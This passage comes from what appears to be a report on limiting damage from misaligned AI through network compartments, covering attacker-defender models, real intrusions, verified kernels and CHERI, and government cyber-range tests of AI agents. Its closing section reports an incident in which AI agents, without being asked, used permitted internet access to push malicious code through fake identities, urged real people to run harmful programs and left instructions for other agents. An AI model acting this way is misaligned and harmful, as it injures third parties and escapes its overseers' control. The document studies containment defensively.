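Designers usually know something about where failures tend to start. Using that knowledge lowers the average loss but can raise the worst one. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, showed this with a model forest on a grid. A spark burns every tree connected to the spot where it lands, and the designer places gaps so that as many trees as possible survive on average. The best layouts have many small patches of trees where sparks are common and a few large patches where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle use the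 term "highly optimized tolerance" for systems like this, which cope very well with the hazards their designer had in mind and badly with others.

Suppose a strip of forest covers 100 hectares, and 90% of sparks land on the 10 hectares at its eastern end. The forester can cut nine firebreaks, which divide the strip into ten patches. Average loss is lowest with five patches of 2 hectares in the east and five of 18 hectares in the west. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) gives a formula that agrees with this result. For a strip, it makes the best patch size inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sparks per hectare. The east has 81 times as many sparks per hectare as the west, so its patches should be one-ninth as large.

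| | Best average | Compromise | Equal patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches in the east | 5 of 2 hectares | 3 of 3.3 hectares | 1 of 10 hectares |
| Patches in the west | 5 of 18 hectares | 7 of 12.9 hectares | 9 of 10 hectares |
| Average fire, expected sparks | 3.6 hectares | 4.3 hectares | 10 hectares |
| Average fire, sparks spread evenly | 16.4 hectares | 11.9 hectares | 10 hectares |
| Fire an arsonist would choose | 18 hectares | 12.9 hectares | 10 hectares |
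| The same with one firebreak breached | 36 hectares | 25.7 hectares | 20 hectares |

The layout with the best average keeps fires small only while sparks land where the forester expects. An arsonist who has seen the map can start a fire in the west, where the forester expects few sparks. Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness on their grid. When they exposed a layout designed for clustered sparks to evenly spread ones, larger fires became more frequent than smaller ones. A single gap in a firebreak also let fire spread to the next patch. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic picture of any particular system, but they see the same pattern in computer networks, which tolerate the loss of a router much better than a bug in the software.

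Equal patches are the best layout both against the arsonist and for sparks that land evenly, so a designer who fears an adversary should plan here as if every hectare were equally likely to burn. In the example, this nearly triples the average fire. The compromise cuts the worst fire by more than a quarter and adds less than a hectare to the average one.

Newman and colleagues found an even better trade-off. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, they weighted large losses heavily enough to rule out losing the whole forest. The average share of the forest left to harvest fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%, though they warn that the drop could be larger in other models. Their method still relies on knowing where sparks are likely to land, so it protects better against accidental fires than against an arsonist.

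### Games against an attacker who moves second

Economists model the adaptive adversary as a player who moves after the designer. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, set up the game like this:

1. The designer chooses a network and distributes a fixed number of defence units among its nodes.
2. The adversary sees all of this and places its own attack units.
3. Undefended nodes under attack fall, along with any undefended nodes the attacker can reach through them. At a node with a attack units and d defence units, the attack succeeds with probability a^γ / (a^γ + d^γ), where γ measures how much an advantage in resources counts. The loser's units disappear.
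4. Successful attack units move on to other nodes, and the fighting continues until one side has no units left.

The designer wants to maximize the value of the surviving network, and the adversary wants to minimize it. A connected group of x nodes has value f(x), which grows faster than linearly with x. A common choice is f(x) = x², which assumes that each node benefits from reaching every other.

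For large networks, if the attack units are a whole multiple of the defence units, a star with all the defence at its centre is the best, or very nearly the best, of the connected designs. The designer has only one place to defend, and the attacker has to pass through it to reach most of the network. Albert and colleagues found hubs to be a weakness, but their hubs had no defences.

*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) compares one star with two stars whose centres are linked. Both cases have 12 nodes, 4 defence units and 4 attack units. The table adds two unconnected stars and assumes that the attacker divides its units evenly between the two halves. The attacker captures four outer nodes at once, so at most eight nodes survive.

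| Design | Expected value, f(x) = x² | Expected value, f(x) = x | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 32 | 4 | 50% |
| Two stars with linked centres | 20 | 3 | 50% |
| Two unconnected stars | 16 | 4 | 25% |

If the two centres are linked, an attacker who has won at one can use its units against the other. Cutting the link halves the chance of losing everything. Whether two unconnected stars are worth having depends on how much of the network's value comes from its connections. Splitting one star into two cuts the expected value in half if value grows with the square of size, but leaves it unchanged if each node is worth the same on its own. A society that cared mainly about the worst case could reasonably choose the unconnected stars either way.

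The outcome also depends on the two sides' resources. With γ = 1, a centre whose attacker has nine times its resources survives only one attack in ten. A design that relies on one strong point is therefore unlikely to hold against an AI system far more capable than its defenders.

Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *Individual security, contagion, and network design*, studied a simpler game in which protection never fails but costs a fixed amount c per node. The adversary picks one node. If that node is unprotected, it falls together with every node that the attack can reach without passing through a protected one. If a single planner decides everything, the best design depends on the cost. For 12 nodes and a value of x², it works out as follows:

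| Cost of protecting a node | Best design | What the attacker destroys | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 2.1 | Connect and protect every node | Nothing | 144 − 12c |
| About 2.1 to 85 | A star with a protected centre | One outer node | 121 − c |
| Above 85 | Two unconnected halves without protection | One half | 36 |

Splitting the network is best when protection is too expensive. This could well be true against a very capable AI system, if no affordable defence is reliable. With this value function, however, dividing the network into more than two parts would lose more value from cut connections than it would save from the attacker. If value were proportional to size, the planner would separate all 12 nodes and lose only one.

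The planner's answer changes when each member pays for its own protection. Some will spend too little, like the water company with its pumps, but an attacker who chooses targets can cause the opposite problem. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models members who each decide how much to spend on security before an infection spreads among them. If the attacker starts the infection where it will do the most damage, one member's spending pushes the attack towards others, so members may spend too much in total. For example, if a thief robs whichever of two banks has the weaker vault, each bank has a reason to outspend the other, even if one of them will be robbed either way.

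Cerdeiro and colleagues found that, against targeted attacks, a fragmented network can be best when members would otherwise overspend on protection, and a sparse connected one when they would underspend. In the first case, the designer disconnects some nodes and sacrifices them to the attacker, so that the rest have less need to protect themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, Dziubinski, Cerdeiro and Goyal found that members do not overspend when attacks are random. The designer should then build a dense network, in which the risk of contagion gives members a reason to protect themselves.

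The best network design depends on the kind of harm as well as the kind of attacker. In another game that Dziubiński and colleagues describe, the adversary destroys up to k nodes and nothing spreads. A designer who cannot defend any nodes should then add links, whereas against contagion the same designer would split the network. Keeping n nodes connected after any k losses takes n(k + 1)/2 links, rounded up, so ten nodes that must withstand two losses need 15 links. A star with a defended centre needs only nine.

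A misaligned AI system could both destroy nodes and spread between them, and no single level of connection protects best against both. This is another reason to share electricity reserves widely but keep control computers in small compartments.

### Why a bound is hard to certify

All these games are simple enough for economists to find the attacker's best move, but finding it for a real network can be extremely difficult. Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2016), in *Robustness of Bidirectional Interdependent Networks*, studied two networks, A and B, that support each other. A node in B keeps working as long as at least one of its supporters in A does. They wanted to find the smallest number of nodes an attacker must remove from A to stop D nodes in B.

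They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The model leaves out most of what makes real networks complicated. For instance, every node has a direct link to a source in its own network, so one node's failure can't cut off its neighbours. The problem is hard only because nodes share supporters. The attacker wants the D nodes that share as many supporters as possible, and if B has 100 nodes and D is 20, there are more than 10²⁰ sets to choose from.

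Parandehgheibi and Modiano proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast approximation method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer for every network. One of their fast methods repeatedly picks whichever node in B takes the fewest removals to stop. It usually does well in simulations, but its answer can be up to D times too high. Suppose the goal is to stop 20 nodes in B, where 20 nodes all rely on the same five supporters and another 20 have five separate supporters each. With bad luck, the method picks the second group and its answer is 100 removals, when five would be enough.

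An error in this direction is harmless to an attacker, who still has a working attack and can look for a smaller one. But an engineer who certified the network against 99 removals would be badly wrong. Certification requires proof that no smaller attack exists, and a failed search doesn't prove that. The difficulty of the search may slow an attacker, but a bound can't depend on that, especially against an AI system that may be better at searching than the engineers were.

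The theorem doesn't rule out certifying particular networks. The problem is also easy for very small values of D. For example, the easiest single node to stop is the one with the fewest supporters. *Finding Critical Nodes in Interdependent Networks with SAT and ILP Solvers* (2022) studies attacks of a given size on two interdependent networks, using exact solvers, which search until they have ruled out any better solution. An earlier paper, *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013), shows that the smallest attack causing total failure can be found quickly if all dependence runs both ways, but that finding it is NP-complete if dependence runs one way. It also found that Italy's power and communication networks were robust to total failure, although parts of them were very vulnerable. A network certified against total failure can therefore still suffer large partial losses.

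Designers can also choose layouts whose worst case is easy to calculate. If compartments have no links of any kind between them, an attack that starts in three of them can destroy at most the three largest, so the maximum damage is the sum of those three sizes. Links added for mutual support may make the network stronger against accidents, but they make its worst case harder to prove. Even an exact solver covers only the links entered into the model.

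## How boundaries between compartments are crossed

In a network model, two nodes without a link can't affect each other. In a real system, a missing link usually means something enforces a rule. A firewall drops the traffic, a processor blocks access to memory, or a guard keeps visitors out of the control room. Rules have exceptions, and software, hardware and people sometimes apply them incorrectly. Premise 2 (harm travels only through known channels) and premise 3 (boundaries hold under attack) depend on how well these rules work, which a map of the network doesn't show.

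### Five ways across

Intruders get from one compartment to another in five main ways:

- Permitted traffic: compartments that work together have to exchange data, and an intruder can send harmful requests along with the legitimate ones.
- Flaws in the boundary: a firewall or operating system may contain a bug that lets traffic through against its own rules.
- Shared administration and suppliers: whoever manages several compartments, or supplies their software, can reach all of them. So can an intruder who takes over that person's account.
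- Removable media: engineers carry files on memory sticks and laptops between networks that have no cable between them.
- People: staff may open a boundary because somebody has tricked, bribed or persuaded them.

Better firewalls help mainly against flaws. In the other four cases, the boundary usually works as intended, but harm still gets through because the owner allowed the channel or never recognized it as one.

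### What repetition does

Suppose each attempt to cross a boundary succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the formula for simple contagion with attempts in place of infected neighbours. If p is 1%, an intruder has an even chance of getting through in 69 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. A program can make 500 attempts quickly and with few resources, so a boundary that stops 99% of attempts may not provide much protection.

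This calculation is often unfair to the defender, because attempts on the same boundary are rarely independent. If a firewall has no flaw that the intruder can find, the five-hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. A success rate of 1% may be an average over some sound boundaries and some weak ones, and then persistence gains the intruder much less:

| What lies behind the 1% average | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
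|---|---|---|---|
| Every boundary gives way in 1% of attempts | 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| Half are sound, half give way in 2% of attempts | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 99 in 100 are sound, the other is wide open | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row is reassuring only for a single boundary. An intruder who can try 500 boundaries, each with an independent 1% chance of being open, again has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one open.

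The formula also assumes that nobody reacts. Suppose the defenders notice each failed attempt with probability q and then shut the intruder out permanently. The chance that the intruder ever gets through is then p / (p + (1 − p)q), or about 17% if p is 1% and q is 5%. Detection helps a great deal if the intruder stays out. If it can return under a new identity each time it is shut out, using up to ten identities in total, its chance of getting through rises to 84%.

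Assuming that attempts to cross a boundary are independent can underestimate the attacker, because an intruder who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time. A success rate measured for human attackers may also be far too low for an AI system.

### An air gap and a trusted update

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known program to have crossed an air gap. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no connection to the Internet. The worm could spread on removable drives, and contractors or an insider probably carried it in. It then varied the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

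The air gap did make the attack harder. The attackers couldn't steer the worm once it was inside, so they had to build in everything it would need to know about the plant. An AI system that could run a copy of itself inside the plant would need less of this preparation, though control-room computers may have far too little computing power to run one.

The NotPetya malware entered firms through a supplier's software update. In June 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Firms that did business in Ukraine installed the infected update as usual. NotPetya then spread by itself inside each firm, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it found on infected computers. Microsoft had fixed the flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya could use the passwords to enter machines that had the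 fix. It left the data on infected machines unrecoverable.

The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The program entered the shipping company Maersk through Ukraine. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs worldwide and lost roughly $250 million to $300 million. To rebuild its network, it needed a directory of its users and computers, and every copy but one was gone. The last copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had accidentally isolated the office there from the network before the attack.

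### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers set out to destroy equipment and data at energy and manufacturing sites in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, lists the targets as at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group that, according to The Hacker News (2026), has links to Russia's security service, but the security firms ESET and Dragos suspect a different group. Humans led the attack, although CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of one of the destructive programs.

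Each wind or solar farm had a device that served as both firewall and gateway for remote maintenance and accepted logins from the Internet without a second form of identification. Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but the same device enforced the division. The attackers had administrator rights on it, so they could give themselves access to every segment. Companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites, which may explain how the attackers reached so many farms.

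The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The controllers that the attackers wrecked handled communication and remote control, and the turbines and panels could run without them. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. Losing all 30 farms still wouldn't have destabilized the Polish grid at the time, because they were too small a part of it. This is a point in favour of small compartments, even if their boundaries fail. Some of the farms' local control computers also survived because their administrator passwords differed from the usual one.

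At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had gained accounts that let them move freely among the organization's computers, so internal boundaries did not stop them. Security software prevented much of the damage by detecting changes to decoy files and halting the destructive program on more than 100 machines where it was already running.

The most interesting crossing took more than three months to reconstruct. It led to a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it back to one of the wind farms:

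1. The attackers took over the wind farm's firewall.
2. The grid operator required its own traffic with the farm's controller to pass over a serial link, a simple connection that carries a limited set of messages. The farm complied. But nobody had set any requirements for the management port of the cellular router on that link, and the port was on the farm's ordinary network.
3. Through the router, the attackers entered a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A misconfiguration let any device on this network contact any other.
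4. One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant. It still had its default password, and it could reach the plant's control systems.

Once inside, the attackers tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's own firewall. Both attempts failed, but the attackers were already behind the firewall. On the day of the attack, they stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system. The staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, and they reset the controllers and reloaded backups while the attackers were still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

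CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but its survey of companies found that the same misconfiguration is common in Poland. An inspection of the wind farm or the plant alone could easily have missed the danger, because neither controlled the network that joined them. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust such private networks no more than the Internet if they can't check the configuration themselves. The attack shows a very clear failure of premise 2, even though the system's designers had thought about separation.

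### Searching for weak boundaries

Defenders want to find such routes before attackers do. Wagner and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory complained that nobody had measured how well the proposed defences for computer networks work, which left practitioners to choose by judgement. One remedy is to have a computer search possible ways of dividing a network and score each on security, cost and how well the organization can still do its job. But a search that tests against one fixed attack will favour a division that protects against that attack and may not protect against others.

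In a study cited by *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), Hemberg, O'Reilly and colleagues evolved attackers and defenders together. They tested attack plans against network configurations in a simulated segmented network, copied the most successful of each with slight changes, and repeated the process. On four network layouts, this method found strong attacks that the researchers hadn't identified beforehand.

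A defence that survives this process has faced a wider range of attackers than any fixed list would provide. But these evolved attackers can only make moves that the simulator allows, so none could have found the Polish mobile network unless a programmer had put it into the model.

Tests on real software avoid some of this problem. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) examined 39 ways of dividing 25 popular applications into compartments. In each case, the researchers treated one side of the boundary as hostile, used a testing program to alter the data that side sent across, and analysed the crashes on the other side. They found 629 distinct weaknesses, and only 3 of the 39 cases had none.

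| Purpose of the compartment | Cases | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Confine an untrusted component | 31 | 379 |
| Shield a sensitive component, such as one that holds keys | 8 | 250 |

The researchers assumed that the walls between compartments worked perfectly. The weaknesses arose because one compartment acted on whatever the other sent. In more than three-quarters of the cases, the hostile compartment could make its victim overwrite memory that it shouldn't have. In all eight cases with a sensitive component, it could make the victim read from memory locations the attacker chose, which defeats the purpose of shielding secrets.

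A small interface was no safer than a large one. The web server Apache exchanges data with its add-on modules through an interface with a single function, and Lefeuvre and colleagues found 71 weaknesses there. The function passes a data structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to further structures. When they moved the boundary to a library that one of the modules relies on, which shares much less data, they found fewer than a fifth as many weaknesses. In all three cases without weaknesses, the application sent data to the other component and never used anything the component sent back.

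The developers of these applications hadn't expected one part of the program to attack another, so the counts mostly apply to compartments added to existing software. A careful new design should do better. The true numbers are probably higher, though, because the tests exercised only part of many interfaces and weren't designed to detect leaks of confidential data.

### One-way links

Hardware can enforce the kind of one-way traffic that made those three interfaces safe. A one-way data link, or data diode, typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The sensor can't send light back, so no software on either side can reverse the flow. A power station can publish its readings over such a link without letting anyone send commands back through it.

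The device guarantees that no signal travels backwards through it. This guarantee holds only if the installers fitted the device the right way round, and it doesn't cover other channels. A station that only sends data out still needs new software from time to time, which may well arrive on a removable drive, as Stuxnet did.

The protection from a one-way link also depends on which side the misaligned AI system is on. A link that only carries data outward protects the station from a system outside. If the system is inside, the same link lets it send out false readings or harmful programs. Reversing the link would stop that, but then nobody outside could use anything the system produced. Adding a second link in the opposite direction would restore two-way communication, but it would also bring back most of the original problem.

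### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

A kernel, the core of an operating system, decides what each program may do and which memory it may use. According to seL4's developers, machine-checked proofs show that the code in every verified version of their kernel behaves exactly as specified. For some versions, further proofs show that a program can't change another program's data, interfere with its resources or learn its information without authorization. Premise 3 requires guarantees like these, which hold for any program running on the kernel, including one that a hostile AI system wrote.

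The main assumptions, most of which come from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, are:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, are either absent or well behaved.
- Whoever sets up the system doesn't give supposedly isolated programs access to each other's memory.

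The guarantee does not cover timing, so a program that cannot read a secret may still be able to infer it from how long an operation takes.

The track record suggests that the proofs are reliable and that concern about their assumptions is justified. Nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. In that time, seL4's developers acknowledge, defects have turned up in unverified versions, such as those that run on several processor cores, and small defects have turned up in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. A sensible attacker would therefore look for flaws in the code outside the proofs.

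Proofs also have to be updated when the software changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification, and that proofs tend to grow with the square of the statement's size. It describes these as problems from before the recent advances in AI. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped researchers verify all of xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The researchers still had to plan the work in detail and decide what to prove. But proofs of this kind are taking less work to produce, which helps defenders more than attackers.

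### What CHERI guarantees

CHERI enforces the boundary in the processor by limiting memory references. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, members of the CHERI project report proving that software on the prototype processor Morello can give up permissions or pass them on, but can't create any that it couldn't already reach. The guarantee holds until control passes to another compartment, which has its own permissions.

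The proof covers the design of the processor's instructions. It doesn't cover the physical chip, timing, power use or some other parts of the system. It assumes a single stream of instructions, a fixed layout of memory, no active external debugger, and that certain privileged instructions are off. The team says it hasn't proved that "Morello is secure". Its work uncovered three errors in the draft design that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm, which made the processor, fixed them before production.

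A chip may not match its specification. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, checked the detailed circuit design of a small CHERI processor against its specification and found around 30 bugs, four of which allowed software to gain permissions it shouldn't have. Even a chip that follows its specification may leak information. Fast processors guess which instructions come next and run them early, and a wrong guess can leave traces that reveal a secret. Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SCHERI*, show that earlier protections for CHERI don't fully prevent these leaks, and prove that their own design prevents them for programs whose timing doesn't otherwise depend on secrets.

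Controlling permissions is also not quite the same as keeping compartments apart. *Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) proves results about compartments themselves, using a simplified version of a CHERI system for small devices. In one example, a trusted compartment K holds two pieces of data, b and c. It gives compartment B access to b, and later compartment C access to c. The proof shows that B can't change c and C can't change b, whatever code they contain.

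The result requires that B and C can't call each other, because otherwise B could pass its access to b on to C. In this system, fixed tables list which compartments may call which, so an engineer can check the condition before anything runs. Premise 2 can therefore be verified within one small device. Rousseau and colleagues leave out interrupts, multiple cores and the protection of secrets. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves a similar property on a full-scale model of Morello's instructions, but only for one example program and without multiple cores.

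CHERI doesn't stop a compartment from misusing access that it legitimately has. It addresses two of the eight classes of interface weakness that Lefeuvre and colleagues distinguish, and part of a third, though some software must be changed first. An electric utility could use CHERI to prevent the program that schedules maintenance from accessing the one that opens circuit breakers. But if the schedule lists the wrong line for engineers to switch off, the processor won't block it.

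## Tests of AI attackers against defended networks

Humans led the attack on the Polish energy sites. The most direct evidence on whether an AI system could cross such boundaries by itself comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, runs several. In each test, an AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works without human help until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

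In April 2026, the best model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. AISI told the models to attack, so these results measure what they can do but don't show whether they would attack unprompted. An incident in July provides some evidence about that.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

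The Last Ones range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or zones, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, including moving between machines inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

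AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the total. In bounding damage, those attempts also count as partial failures of the boundaries, because an intruder that never reaches the database may still be able to wreck the machines it has taken over.

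An attacker that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts. A larger computing budget also improves the attacker's chances. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress, without levelling off. A boundary that holds against a small budget may therefore fail against a large one.

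Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It is more relevant to infrastructure because the worst damage at a power station usually requires access to the equipment that runs it. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack at first, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

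*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to complete both ranges. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. That improvement could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not unique to one company's model.

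Neither range was a hard test of boundaries. Both contained weaknesses that AISI put there for the models to find. AISI also acknowledges that in its ranges at the time, the attacker started with access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

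### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted attack path, to test whether models can find and exploit an unintended one (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI's range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three parts, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own Active Directory forest. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of them, so an administrator of one forest doesn't automatically control another. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive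 work, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on the machines.

The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and gave them no other guidance. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.

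| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the range to last much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with more time or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

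The two Astra models went beyond known methods by forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Protecting every boundary against known attacks may therefore not be enough. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. The NCSC called the development "a major step change" in what AI can do offensively.

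A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better start than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services, and the computers that manage accounts, without first taking over the machines on the outside. A company worried about outsiders can therefore discount the result somewhat. The mistake matters less for the question of limiting damage from a misaligned system, because that system already has legitimate access to one compartment. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to run separate tests for attackers starting outside the network and attackers with a foothold inside.

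However, the same mistake weakened the test of internal boundaries. A model that could contact the account-management computers directly may not have needed to pass through the corporate or management parts of the network to reach the research part. So Zero Energy is strong evidence that current models can take over well-protected machines and accounts they can reach, but weaker evidence that they can get through three well-separated compartments in a row.

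Some other conditions also favoured the attacker:

- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the machine, because it worked badly inside a simulation. That feature is itself a small compartment.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other conditions made the attack harder than a real one might be. The models had no internet access, and there were no employees to deceive. The network was small, with no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. A small network takes less time to explore but has fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do, and Zorz adds that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human helper could improve the results.

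### Real products and active defenders

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

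This seems to conflict with Zero Energy, where the same model succeeded every time. One likely reason for the difference is that a network offers many possible ways in and an attacker needs only one, while each of Irregular's challenges sets an objective on a particular product. "Hardened" can also mean different things. Zero Energy followed many standard good practices, but a network that does so can still contain products with undiscovered flaws.

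Irregular's examples also show boundaries at different scales. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that let it run its own code, but only with the database server's permissions. It also found a way to run its own code in part of a common web browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, a compartment that confines code from web pages. An attack on an ordinary browser would also have had to break out of that sandbox. A permission boundary failed on an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

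Active defenders might do better than unattended barriers, because AI attackers have tended to be conspicuous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that current models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of cyber ranges published in June, included defences on individual machines. Models sometimes got past these defences, but they missed hidden routes, struggled with long sequences of steps after getting in, and left warning signals. Their results also varied a lot from run to run.

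Both findings predate the Astra models, and models have clearly become better at long attacks since then. Their stealth may have improved less. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it improved on nearly everything else. Defenders could still stop a model that gets in every time if it sets off alarms and they respond quickly enough.

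Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, so it could not settle this. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, and AISI has said since April that it intends to add monitoring and real-time response. In the tests described in *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an AI defender gets 30 minutes to prepare before an AI attacker starts, then watches the logs and responds by blocking addresses, locking accounts and isolating services. The researchers record how many machines the attacker takes over and how long the defender takes to notice. They mainly study whether investigators can identify attackers from their methods, but the same set-up could be used to test compartments, by running it on divided and undivided versions of one network and comparing the losses.

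### The incident of July 2026

An AI system can cross a boundary without breaching it if its operators have left a way through. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at challenges on two cyber ranges. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organizations without being asked to.

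| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

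All the harmful actions went through a channel that AISI had opened on purpose. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems, so a sandbox that was harder to escape would have made no difference, and the incident is no evidence that the existing one would have held. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Premise 2 therefore requires the designers to know both what channels exist and what a particular system could do with each one.

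The agents' sandboxes were also not fully separate, because all of them could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One agent left public messages there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. RAND saw a related effect in its own tests, where one model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in the same target.

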